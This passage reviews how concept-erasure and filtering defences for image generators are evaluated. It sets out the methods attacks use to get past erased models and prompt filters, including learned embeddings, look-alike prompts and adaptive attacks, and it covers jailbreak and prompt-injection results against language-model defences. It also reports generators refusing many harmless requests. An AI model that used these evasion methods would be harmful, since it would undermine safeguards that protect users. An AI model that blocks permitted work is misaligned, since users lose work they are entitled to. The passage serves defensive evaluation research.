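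The count of 40 is generous because it uses the better of two versions of the test for each combination. In a new test with everything fixed in advance, the adjustment brought back cats in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) from a UCE-protected model, compared with 76% for the same combination in the main results. A random adjustment brought back none. The adjustment comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Shi and colleagues say that how much knowledge remains after erasure is still unresolved.

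*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) states more confidently that current methods "simply suppress the model outputs", and proposes quick recovery as a sign that erasure is unreliable. Together, the results make a good case that ESD and UCE mostly steer away from a concept, because several probes that supply different information agree. The case is weaker for STEREO, which resists learned embeddings and fails mainly when the attacker supplies a picture or the start of one.

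When Pham and colleagues tested learned embeddings, they used a model trained without the subject as a control. Testers could settle more of these cases by using the same control with the other probes. If the erased model scores no higher than the control, the probe has given no evidence of stored knowledge, even if the subject appears in many of the pictures.

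## Why defences trained against white-box attacks can fail on other inputs

Some erasure methods attack the model while erasing a concept, so that it learns to resist the attacks as well as the concept's plain name. This is called adversarial training, and researchers first developed it for image classifiers. It protects well against attacks like those used in training, but less reliably against other inputs, such as learned embeddings or ordinary sentences about something that looks like the prohibited subject.

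### Erasure as a min-max problem

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An inner search looks for an input that makes the current model draw the erased concept, and an outer step changes the model so that this input stops working. In symbols:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{c'\in S}\ R(\theta,c')$$

Here *θ* denotes the weights being trained, *c′* is an input, *S* is the set of inputs the inner search can reach, and *R* measures how strongly the model reproduces the concept. The defender wants weights that keep *R* low even for the worst input in *S*.

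Success on this problem doesn't guarantee that the defence will work on inputs outside *S*. The inner search can also miss the worst input in *S*, because it has to be fast enough to run repeatedly during training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use a looser version for their method, AdvUnlearn, in which the attacker and the defender have different losses:

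$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell(\theta,c^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad c^{*}=\arg\min_{c'\in S}\ \mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)\right\|_2^2$$

The inner search uses P4D's objective, with *c* as the concept being erased. The outer loss, *ℓ*, is ESD's loss applied to the input the search finds, plus a term that keeps the model's predictions stable on 243 harmless prompts.

The inner search takes most of the training time. With 30 search steps, each of the 1,000 training iterations took 79 seconds on one workstation card, or about 22 hours in total. With a single step, each iteration took 12 seconds, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against the finished model rose from 21.1% to 28.9%.

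### What each inner search covers

Three other methods follow the same pattern with different searches. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains small added modules. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) builds on ESD. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) separates the search from the final erasure.

| Method | Inputs covered by the inner search | What the outer step changes |
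|---|---|---|
| Receler | Free vectors added after the concept's name | Small modules placed after each cross-attention layer |
| RACE | Small shifts in the concept's text vectors, tried at one denoising step | The denoiser |
| AdvUnlearn | One free vector placed before the concept's name | The text encoder |
| STEREO | Learned embeddings, collected over repeated rounds of erasing and attacking | The original model, fine-tuned once against the whole collection |

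All four searches work with vectors, and none of them tries out sentences that a person might write.

RACE has the narrowest search, since it can change each number in the text vectors by at most 0.1. It still cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 80% to 47% for nudity and from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh's style. The rate fell much less for violence, from 79% to 68%, and for illegal acts, from 85% to 80%. Very different scenes can count as violent or illegal, so the vectors close to a single word's probably cover few of the prompts that produce them.

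AdvUnlearn had larger gains. Compared with ESD, it cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.2% to 21.1% for nudity, from 36% to 2% for Van Gogh's style and from 60% to 6% for churches. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an "unseen attack strategy", but its target is nearly the same as P4D's, which AdvUnlearn trains against. Attacks using learned embeddings are a more independent test, and they succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 39.4% of cases for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 36% for churches. AdvUnlearn's inner search also uses a free vector, but attaches it to the concept's name, whereas the embedding attack fits a new vector to several pictures of the subject.

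The strength of the defence also depends on which component is trained. When the team applied the same training to the denoiser instead of the text encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64.8% of the nudity prompts. The trained text encoder can also be used in other models, but it protects some better than others. The attack's success rate was 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model used in training, and 61.3% in DreamShaper, a customised model.

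Receler provides evidence that adversarial training with a search over vectors can also help against prompts in ordinary language. For each of ten objects, Huang, Chang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts, many of which described the object without using its usual name. A detector found the erased object in 17.6% of Receler's pictures, compared with 39.9% of ESD's. Without adversarial training, Receler's rate was 26.3%. Receler's rates for individual objects ranged from 0.7% for cats to 62.0% for automobiles, although automobiles also appeared in 46.7% of pictures from plain prompts. Ring-A-Bell's success rate also varied widely by subject, at 1.1% for nudity and 59.2% for violence.

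Srivatsan and colleagues designed STEREO to address the weakness against learned embeddings. They argue that earlier methods searched too little, which left "blind spots", and lost image quality because the model had to stay useful while resisting a growing list of attacks. STEREO therefore uses the repeated attacks only to collect embeddings. It then discards the altered model and erases the concept once from the original, using a harmless "anchor" concept to help preserve other content.

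Later studies support the claim about robustness more than the claim about quality. *SuMa* (2025) reports that learned embeddings defeat AdvUnlearn and RACE, and that STEREO resists them but lowers image quality. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that STEREO and another method, DUO, are generally more robust than competing methods but significantly degrade concepts that should be preserved. STEREO's protection also weakened when the original model generated the early stage of the image, a kind of input that STEREO's search did not cover.

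### Prompts that describe look-alikes

In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested erased models with prompts that describe harmless things in ordinary words but tend to produce pictures that look prohibited. A language model wrote the prompts using PGJ, the rewriting attack that Jin and colleagues had also tested. The defining condition is that the text encoder places the prompt closer to a harmless request than to an explicit one:

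$$\cos\big(E(l),E(h)\big)-\cos\big(E(l),E(p)\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here *E* is the text encoder, *l* the look-alike prompt, *h* a similar harmless prompt, *p* the explicit prompt and *δ* a chosen margin. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

This condition suggests why adversarial training might miss such prompts. The inner searches start from the concept's name or from pictures of the concept, so they may never come near a vector that the encoder treats as harmless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the model's internal activity and found that look-alike prompts at first behaved like harmless ones, then moved towards the explicit ones partway through denoising. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, which has already run by then.

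The table gives the share of pictures flagged for nudity. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 45% | 94% | 73% | 98% |
| ESD-u | 39% | 96% | 58% | 80% |
| Receler | 8% | 4% | 32% | 20% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 1% | 8% | 17% |

AdvUnlearn did best of the four in every column, but it was weakest against look-alikes. For violence, look-alikes succeeded 23% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 65% against the unprotected model. The study didn't include RACE or STEREO.

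The 17% overstates how much nudity AdvUnlearn let through, because the team set NudeNet to flag bare armpits, bellies and feet as well as breasts, buttocks and genitals. Armpits, bellies and feet made up 20 of the 26 detections in AdvUnlearn's look-alike pictures, so at most six of the 89 pictures (6.7%) showed anything more explicit. A stricter count that excluded these three body parts would lower the other columns too. On MMA-Diffusion's prompts, 77 of AdvUnlearn's 79 detections were armpits and only one was more explicit than a belly. The single detection on Ring-A-Bell's prompts was also an armpit. The contrast between look-alikes and the other two attacks therefore remains under the stricter count.

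*AEGIS* (2026), an unrelated defence with the same name, addresses a similar problem. It notes that prompts related to an erased concept can bring it back if they were missing from training, and that making a model more robust tends to worsen the other images it generates.

### Repairing the weakness or moving it

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also retrained some of the older defences with look-alike prompts. On new look-alikes, the attack success rate for nudity fell from 17% to 0% with AdvUnlearn and from 79.8% to 0% with ESD. With 89 test prompts, a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

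The published attack success rate for violence with the retrained AdvUnlearn is 6.74%, down from 23%, but this looks like a copying error. The test had 121 violence prompts, so eight successes would give 6.6% and nine would give 7.4%. The rate and both image-quality scores are also identical to those for ConceptPrune, a different method, on nudity. Retraining may well have helped with violence, but the figure is too doubtful to show how much.

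For nudity, the retrained models must have learned more than a list of forbidden sentences, because the test prompts were new to them. But the same rewriting method apparently produced both the training and the test prompts, so a different language model or a human writer might find look-alikes that still work. The team tested the retrained models only on look-alikes, so the results don't show whether the models became more vulnerable to Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion or learned embeddings.

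A tester could test the retrained model against its old attacks, look-alikes from a new source and a fresh white-box search. Training on a fixed set of look-alikes is also weaker than the min-max approach, which would involve finding new ones after every change to the model. That would take a lot of computation, because each round would need a language model to write prompts, and an image generator and a judge to test them.

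Look-alike prompts describe harmless things, so a model that learns to resist them may also refuse or distort innocent requests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that retraining clearly causes this kind of damage. Their quality scores support this for ESD and ConceptPrune, but both of AdvUnlearn's scores improved in the nudity test. Those scores come from everyday captions, but the damage would be most likely on requests that resemble the look-alikes. For such requests, the study offers only example pictures from the retrained models.

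The team's own defence, AEGIS, offers some hope that fitting a defence to look-alikes can help against other attacks. AEGIS uses look-alike prompts to find the small share of attention units in the denoiser that respond most to prohibited content, then pushes their output away from that content during generation. With AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity appeared in 3% of pictures from new look-alikes, 2% from I2P prompts and 1% from MMA-Diffusion's prompts. The rate for Ring-A-Bell prompts was 9%, compared with 1% under AdvUnlearn. Protection was much weaker on the newer FLUX.1, where look-alikes succeeded 39.7% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 47.8%.

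### Odd tokens and fluent rewrites

Prompt filters also perform differently on different kinds of attack. A gradient search chooses tokens for their effect on the model, whether or not they make sense together, so its prompts often contain word fragments and strange sequences. Jin and colleagues tested filters on prompts released with MMA-Diffusion, as written and with the non-dictionary words removed. These prompts are about nudity, so the table compares them with ordinary sexual prompts. Each figure is the share of prompts that the filter caught.

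| Filter | Ordinary sexual prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts | The same, without non-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 30.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.7% | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 75.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 86.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 99.1% | 87.5% |

The attack worked against the keyword list, which caught less than half as many of the attack prompts as of the plain requests. The last four filters caught more of the attack prompts than of the plain requests. Non-words seem to explain this for the two GPT models, which no longer caught more of the attack prompts once the non-words were removed. The two small classifiers still kept most of the difference, so they must be reacting to something else, perhaps suggestive words or unnatural phrasing.

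Fluent rewrites get past filters much more easily, but most of those that pass produce harmless pictures, as PGJ's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. DACA, another attack that uses a language model to alter requests, had similar results.

The table gives averages over the seven generators in JailbreakDiffBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter.

| Attack | Passed both filters | Passed and produced a harmful picture |
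|---|---|---|
| DACA | 55.7% | 6.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| PGJ | 50.9% | 4.0% |

A developer who tests a prompt filter only on prompts generated with gradients will overestimate how many attack prompts it can catch, even though PGJ produced slightly fewer harmful images than MMA-Diffusion.

PGJ looks far more effective in the *AEGIS* study than in Jin and colleagues' tests. In *AEGIS*, its nudity prompts produced flagged pictures 98% of the time on the unprotected model, but that test had no filters and used a detector that counts bare armpits as nudity. Jin and colleagues tested many other subjects as well and used GPT-4o as the judge. They also counted only prompts that had passed the filters, and those prompts were probably milder than the rest.

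### Gradient masking

A defence can also appear to resist white-box attacks because it makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, which is called gradient masking. The harmful inputs still exist, but a search that follows gradients can't find them.

Consider an image filter that gives each picture *x* a risk score, *s*(*x*), and blocks it if the score is above 0.5. Its verdict is:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)\le 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } s(x)>0.5\end{cases}$$

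Changing a blocked picture slightly usually leaves the verdict *F* at 0, so the gradient of *F* is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker which changes to make. A white-box attacker can instead use the gradient of the score *s*, which shows which changes lower the score. Someone who tries many pictures may also find one that passes, without using a gradient.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways this problem arises in image classifiers. A defence may include an operation with no useful gradient, like the threshold above. It may add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it may repeat computations so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. They found the problem in seven of nine recent defences, then defeated six of those completely and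 one partly with attacks that worked around it.

They also listed warning signs. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same defence. Another is that a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, since extra steps should help if the gradients are useful. A third is that random guessing finds harmful inputs where the gradient search found none.

Image generators can have similar problems, as when SLD's steering hid some working prompts from P4D's search.

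Published results for AdvUnlearn and RACE don't show the main warning sign of masking. Against AdvUnlearn, the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 21.1% of the nudity prompts, while PEZ and PH2P, which build a prompt to match a target image, succeeded on 3.5% and 5.6%. Against RACE, the white-box attacks succeeded on 47% and 49%, and PEZ on 2%. These results are reassuring but don't rule out masking, because a stronger white-box attack might have succeeded more often.

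### Why a black-box attack sometimes wins

The best white-box attack on a system can't do worse than the best black-box attack on it, so if a black-box attack does better in testing, something was wrong with the white-box test. Masking is only one possible cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | The defence makes the gradients useless or misleading | Switch off or approximate the suspected part during the search, then restore it to score the results |
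| Weak search | The gradients are useful, but the attack stops too early or starts in a bad place | Add steps, starting points and prompt lengths, and see whether the success rate keeps rising |
| Different parts of the system | The white-box attack ignores a filter that the black-box attack takes into account | Run both attacks on the generator alone, then on the complete system |

Ring-A-Bell's success rate of under 1% in JailbreakDiffBench is an example of the last cause, because better gradients from the image generator wouldn't have helped its prompts get past GPT-4o-mini.

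P4D's tests against ESD show how a weak search can make a white-box attack look less effective than a black-box one. P4D's success rate was at most 59% at any single prompt length, but 78% when the results for all three lengths were combined. A hypothetical black-box attack with a 65% success rate would therefore have beaten P4D at any one length, but not at all three combined.

Against AdvUnlearn, look-alikes succeeded more often than Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. Some papers call those two attacks white-box, but neither used AdvUnlearn's gradients in that test, so gradient masking can't explain the difference. Learned embeddings do use those gradients, and they succeeded in 39.4% of cases in a separate test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, compared with 17% for the look-alikes.

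A tester who suspects that the white-box attack's search is weak can also start that search from the prompt the black-box attack found. If the search always keeps the best prompt so far, it can't end with a worse one than it started with.

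## Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers often test a new defence with attacks that others built to defeat older ones. *FlowErase-RL* and *ActErase* (2026), which both present erasure methods, use the same four attacks: MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. Low success rates in such a test show only that the defence resists these four attacks. It may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who has studied that defence.

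### What a fixed list misses

Prompts get onto a list because they worked on an earlier system. Almost any change to a model will stop some of them from working, even a change that lets just as many other prompts through. Let *L* be the list, *S* every prompt the attacker could submit, and *s*(*c*) the chance that prompt *c* succeeds:

$$\max_{c\in L}s(c)\ \le\ \max_{c\in S}s(c)$$

The test measures the left side, but the developer needs to know the right side.

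P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk can also search for new prompts on each model. That is a better test than reusing old prompts, but both attacks look only at the denoiser's predictions, so they ignore a filter placed in front of it. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the objective:

$$\min_{c'}\ L_{\text{harm}}(c')+\lambda\,L_{\text{defence}}(c')$$

The first term falls as the model gets closer to producing the prohibited picture, and the second falls as the prompt becomes less likely to trigger the defence. The coefficient *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. If the defence only changes the model's weights, the attacker can drop the second term and calculate the first on the changed model.

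*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the developer has fully specified the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker can study the new version and try again.

An adaptive attack takes account of how the defence works, which access to the weights alone doesn't guarantee. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker as someone who may inspect the released model but attacks only through prompts. Such a person could still run P4D unchanged. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out three principles for testing erasure: the search for failures should be adaptive, any claim of robustness should include a clear description of the attacker, and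 the test should cover whether outsiders can detect the erasure as well as how often attacks succeed.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first learned this lesson with image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues pointed out that people had tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so an attack might fail on a new defence merely because the attack's settings were wrong. They considered tests with non-adaptive attacks, which aren't tailored to the defence being tested, "of very limited utility". They also called robustness a "negative goal", because nobody can show directly that no attack works. The evidence for a defence is that people tried hard to break it and failed.

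Developers took the advice, but their tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one using known techniques, even though almost all had come with an adaptive test.

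One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive for an earlier defence. Another was to optimise what Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent objective, where a better score doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Even a perfect search on such an objective can return an input that doesn't work. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

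Image-classifier researchers have a popular automated test, AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic checks that each search has finished. AutoAttack runs a new search on each model, so its inputs don't become outdated, but it can't account for components invented later.

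*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of language-model defences had meanwhile gone back to using fixed lists of attacks and attacks with small budgets. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with general methods tuned to each one: gradient search, reinforcement learning, automated rewriting and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Of four separate filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71%. The team checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automated judge don't explain them.

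People still did better than programs. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while every test was beaten by at least one contestant. That comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of people put in far more effort than one tester could.

Carlini is an author of all four papers, so their findings aren't independent. But other people can check whether an attack works. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of the thirteen defences, one team didn't reply and all the others acknowledged that the attacks were effective.

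The 90% figure is weak evidence of the success rate to expect on an image generator. Ten of the 12 language-model defences were tested against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. This has no close equivalent in a generator that takes only a user's prompt. The other two were tested against jailbreaks, which are more comparable, and the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. However, a language model can often work out what a disguised request means, whereas an older image generator may draw something harmless, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually did with PGJ's rewrites.

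Adapted attacks can outperform old ones against image generators. In M-ErasureBench, for example, learned embeddings worked far better against Receler when the attacker fitted them to the erased model instead of the original model.

### Two image defences with adaptive tests

SafeGuider, from October 2025, works on the prompt. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the marker's vector sums up the prompt's meaning. SafeGuider uses a small neural network to turn this vector into a safety score. If the score is too low, it removes words until the score rises, then generates a picture from the remaining words. AEGIS, from July 2026, works inside the denoiser, where it pushes selected attention units away from prohibited content. The team that built each defence also designed the adaptive attack against it.

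| | SafeGuider | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | The generator and the whole defence | The generator and the attention units that AEGIS adjusts |
| What the attacker changed | The text prompt | The vectors of a few tokens at the end of the prompt |
| What the attacker optimised | Closeness to an explicit request, and a high safety score | Low activity in the direction AEGIS looks for, and closeness to the original prompt |
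| Size of the search | Several balances between the two aims; no number of steps or restarts given | The same |
| Highest success rate | 1.84% | Near zero |
| Left untried | Measuring harm at the denoiser; starting from look-alike prompts | Rewarding an unsafe picture; starting from prompts that already worked |

#### SafeGuider's 1.84%

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, started from prompts released with P4D and added a term for the safety score to MMA-Diffusion's objective. They calculated the success rate as a product:

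$$\text{success rate}=P(\text{pass})\times P(\text{harmful picture}\mid\text{pass})$$

When the search aimed only at a high safety score, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but 13.33% of those produced nudity, so the success rate was 0.98%. Balancing the two aims equally gave the highest success rate, 1.84%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, in which case 1.84% would be four successes, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.6%.

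The 1.84% counts only prompts that passed the safety check as written, so it leaves out the pictures SafeGuider generates from prompts it catches and rewrites. Some of those pictures may still be explicit. On the unmodified P4D prompts, SafeGuider removed 82.57% of the explicit content that NudeNet had detected, but not all of it. The 1.84% is therefore a result for the check alone, not the complete system.

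Qi and colleagues attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims, because a prompt needs a harmful meaning to produce a harmful picture and the safety check detects harmful meaning. That conflict exists for the objective they chose, which moves the prompt's vectors towards those of an explicit request. But the denoiser uses all of the prompt's vectors, while SafeGuider checks only one. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk measure harm at the denoiser, and the team could have combined either attack's objective with the safety score.

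Using MMA-Diffusion also made the test easier for the defence, because Qi and colleagues had included prompts from that attack in the safety check's training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that testing with an attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness.

The SafeGuider paper considers one more attack, which replaces the vector SafeGuider checks with one from a harmless prompt. The attack gets past the check, but the paper sets it aside because no text prompt corresponds to the result. That is reasonable for a service that accepts only text. Someone running the model on their own computer could supply the vector directly, but they could also remove SafeGuider.

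A later test found larger gaps in SafeGuider, using an attack that had not been adapted to it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran their look-alike prompts through SafeGuider, and NudeNet flagged 37% of the resulting pictures. As in the team's other tests, the count included bare armpits, so the rate for explicit nudity was probably lower.

#### AEGIS's near-zero rate

AEGIS compares the output of each selected attention unit with the same unit's output for a reference prompt that names the prohibited content. If *u* is the cosine similarity between the two, the strength of the push is:

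$$\omega=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{u}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

The adaptive attacker tries to lower the activity in the reference direction so that AEGIS doesn't change the picture. The search lowered the activity, but the prompts moved far from the originals and almost none of the pictures were unsafe. Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evading the mechanism doesn't bring the unsafe content back.

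That conclusion is premature, because the attacker may never have evaded the mechanism. The team set *β* to 0.01, so AEGIS pushes at full strength whenever the similarity is 0.01 or higher. Cutting the similarity from 0.30 to 0.05 would count as progress on the attacker's objective but wouldn't weaken the push. *AEGIS* reports that the attacker "partially" suppressed the activity, but doesn't report how often the push weakened or stopped.

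The objective is also inconsistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. It rewards low activity and closeness to the original prompt, but a prompt could score well on both and still produce a harmless picture. A stronger attack would calculate the harm term from the denoiser's predictions or the finished picture, with AEGIS running.

### Who should design the attack

The developers of a defence know it best and can test it before anyone relies on it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time trying to break their defence by hand. But a developer who has worked on a defence for months has little reason to keep going once an attack fails, since they hoped it would fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises developers to switch their frame of mind completely at this point. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, which suggests that many developers don't manage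 to make this switch.

Outsiders have found mistakes that developers missed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, and broke it by fixing one line of code. The original evaluation did not include an adaptive attack. It also reported 30% accuracy under attack for a competing defence whose true accuracy was above 90%.

That last error shows why a rival's retest needs checking too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues were comparing SafeGuider with their own defence, so they had no incentive to find SafeGuider's best settings. A test by people with no stake in either defence would be the most convincing, but such tests are rare. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

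Developers can make outside tests easier by releasing their code and the exact model they evaluated. In one re-evaluation, the testers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Qi and colleagues released SafeGuider's code, so anyone can try a stronger attack on it.

### Checks for a weak attack

Readers can often spot a weak attack from the published results. The checks below come mostly from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which warns that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every check on its list.

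A test should give the attacker a large enough budget for the success rate to level off. If doubling the number of search steps still raises the success rate, the test stopped too early. White-box attacks on image classifiers usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one needed a million, and black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries. The SafeGuider and AEGIS papers show how success changes with the weight the attacker puts on evasion relative to its other aim. This doesn't test a larger budget, because putting more weight on evasion doesn't make the attacker stronger.

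**Does the attack work when the defence is off?** The success rate of a broken attack also levels off, at zero. To rule this out, a tester can run the finished attack prompts on the unprotected model. Qi and colleagues report a success rate of 87.22% without SafeGuider, but that figure is for P4D prompts they had not yet adapted. Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe generating pictures only with AEGIS on. Their prompts differed so much from the originals that they might not have produced unsafe pictures on any model. A tester can also weaken the defence in stages. If the attack works, its success rate should rise gradually.

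An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. AEGIS's results fail this check. Ring-A-Bell's prompts, written without knowledge of AEGIS, succeeded 9% of the time for nudity and 3% for violence, while the attacker with full knowledge had a success rate near zero. SafeGuider's result is doubtful for a similar reason. Of the sexual prompts in I2P, 5.48% passed its safety check unchanged. If more than about a third of those produced nudity, ordinary prompts succeeded more often than the adaptive attack, whose success rate was 1.84%.

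A tester can avoid this problem by counting a request as broken if any attack breaks it. Let *s<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *i* and 0 if it fails:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}s_i(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a)$$

If two attacks each succeed on 10 of 100 requests and never on the same one, an attacker who can try both has a success rate of 20%, compared with 10% for either attack alone.

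A black-box attacker can adapt too, but sending a fixed list of prompts to a hosted service tests only an attacker who never learns from refusals. In a fairer test, the attacker knows how the defence works, has a set query budget and can base each new prompt on earlier responses. Feedback can be enough to get past a defence even without that knowledge. Against one of the language-model defences, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

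The failure of one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Two attacks that learned from the system's responses never succeeded against the strict filter on Kharlapenko and colleagues' FLUX.2 system, but a third, RISE, got some pictures past it.

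## Counting the costs of a defence and reporting the result

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *OVERT* about image generators that refuse harmless requests. A tester therefore also has to send harmless requests and measure how many the system blocks, the quality of the pictures it produces, and whether it can still draw subjects the defence does not target.

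### Blocked requests

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Jin and colleagues measured this rate in JailbreakDiffBench, along with the share of harmful material each filter caught.

| Filter | Harmful material caught | Harmless material blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, checking prompts | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, checking prompts, with worked examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |
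| GPT-4o-mini, checking prompts | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service, checking prompts | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, checking finished pictures | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o has the highest catch rate of any prompt filter in the table, but it also blocks more than half of harmless prompts. If 100 of every 10,000 requests to a service were harmful, GPT-4o would block 91 of those and about 5,430 harmless ones, so 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. As an image filter, it would block 86 harmful pictures and about 290 harmless ones. The harmless pictures may have been easier to judge than the harmless prompts, which could explain some of the improvement.

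False positives add up when a system has several filters. Jin and colleagues ran their attacks on a system that combined GPT-4o-mini with an image classifier that wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless pictures. If the two filters' mistakes are unrelated, the system blocks about 17% of harmless requests:

$$1-(1-0.138)(1-0.042)\approx 0.17$$

OVERT is a harder test, with harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request to show a crime in a video game. In 2025, the web version of DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% of them, while the version for software developers refused 18.5%. These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused.

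The paper also found that systems which handled harmful prompts more safely tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It calls this a fundamental trade-off, but its own results show that the trade-off isn't strict. The developer version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Google's Imagen 3 (18.5% against 29.1%) and also gave safe responses to more of the harmful ones (67.4% against 57.5%). On illegal activities, the web version of DALL·E 3 refused harmless prompts more often than their harmful counterparts (74% against 67%).

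### Poor pictures and wrong pictures

Some defences block no requests but make the resulting images worse. Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities so that image generators would accept them. Refusals by the web version of DALL·E 3 fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

The CLIP score, which rises as a picture gets closer to its prompt, is usually 100 times the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the picture *x* and the prompt *p*:

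$$\text{CLIP score}=100\,\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\,E_{\text{text}}(p)\big)$$

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A neural network describes each picture as a list of features. If *μ* is the average of those features and *Σ* their covariance, with *r* for real pictures and *g* for generated ones, then:

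$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, but FID ignores the prompts, so a model can score well with good-looking images that don't match them. Testers therefore usually also report a measure of how well the images match the prompts.

Chen and colleagues calculated them on 10,000 everyday captions. The second column gives the fall in unsafe pictures on four sets of ordinary harmful prompts.

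| Method | Fall in unsafe pictures | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.8 | 24.7 |
| SLD, medium | 58.4% | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| SLD, strong | 80.2% | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| SLD, maximum | 91.8% | 33.4 | 23.8 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.2 | 16.4 |

Stronger SLD settings improved safety but steadily reduced image quality. ESD-u had the best FID of the 13 methods but hardly reduced the number of unsafe images. MACE reduced quality the most and was still less safe than any SLD setting on these prompts, although it was much stronger against Ring-A-Bell.

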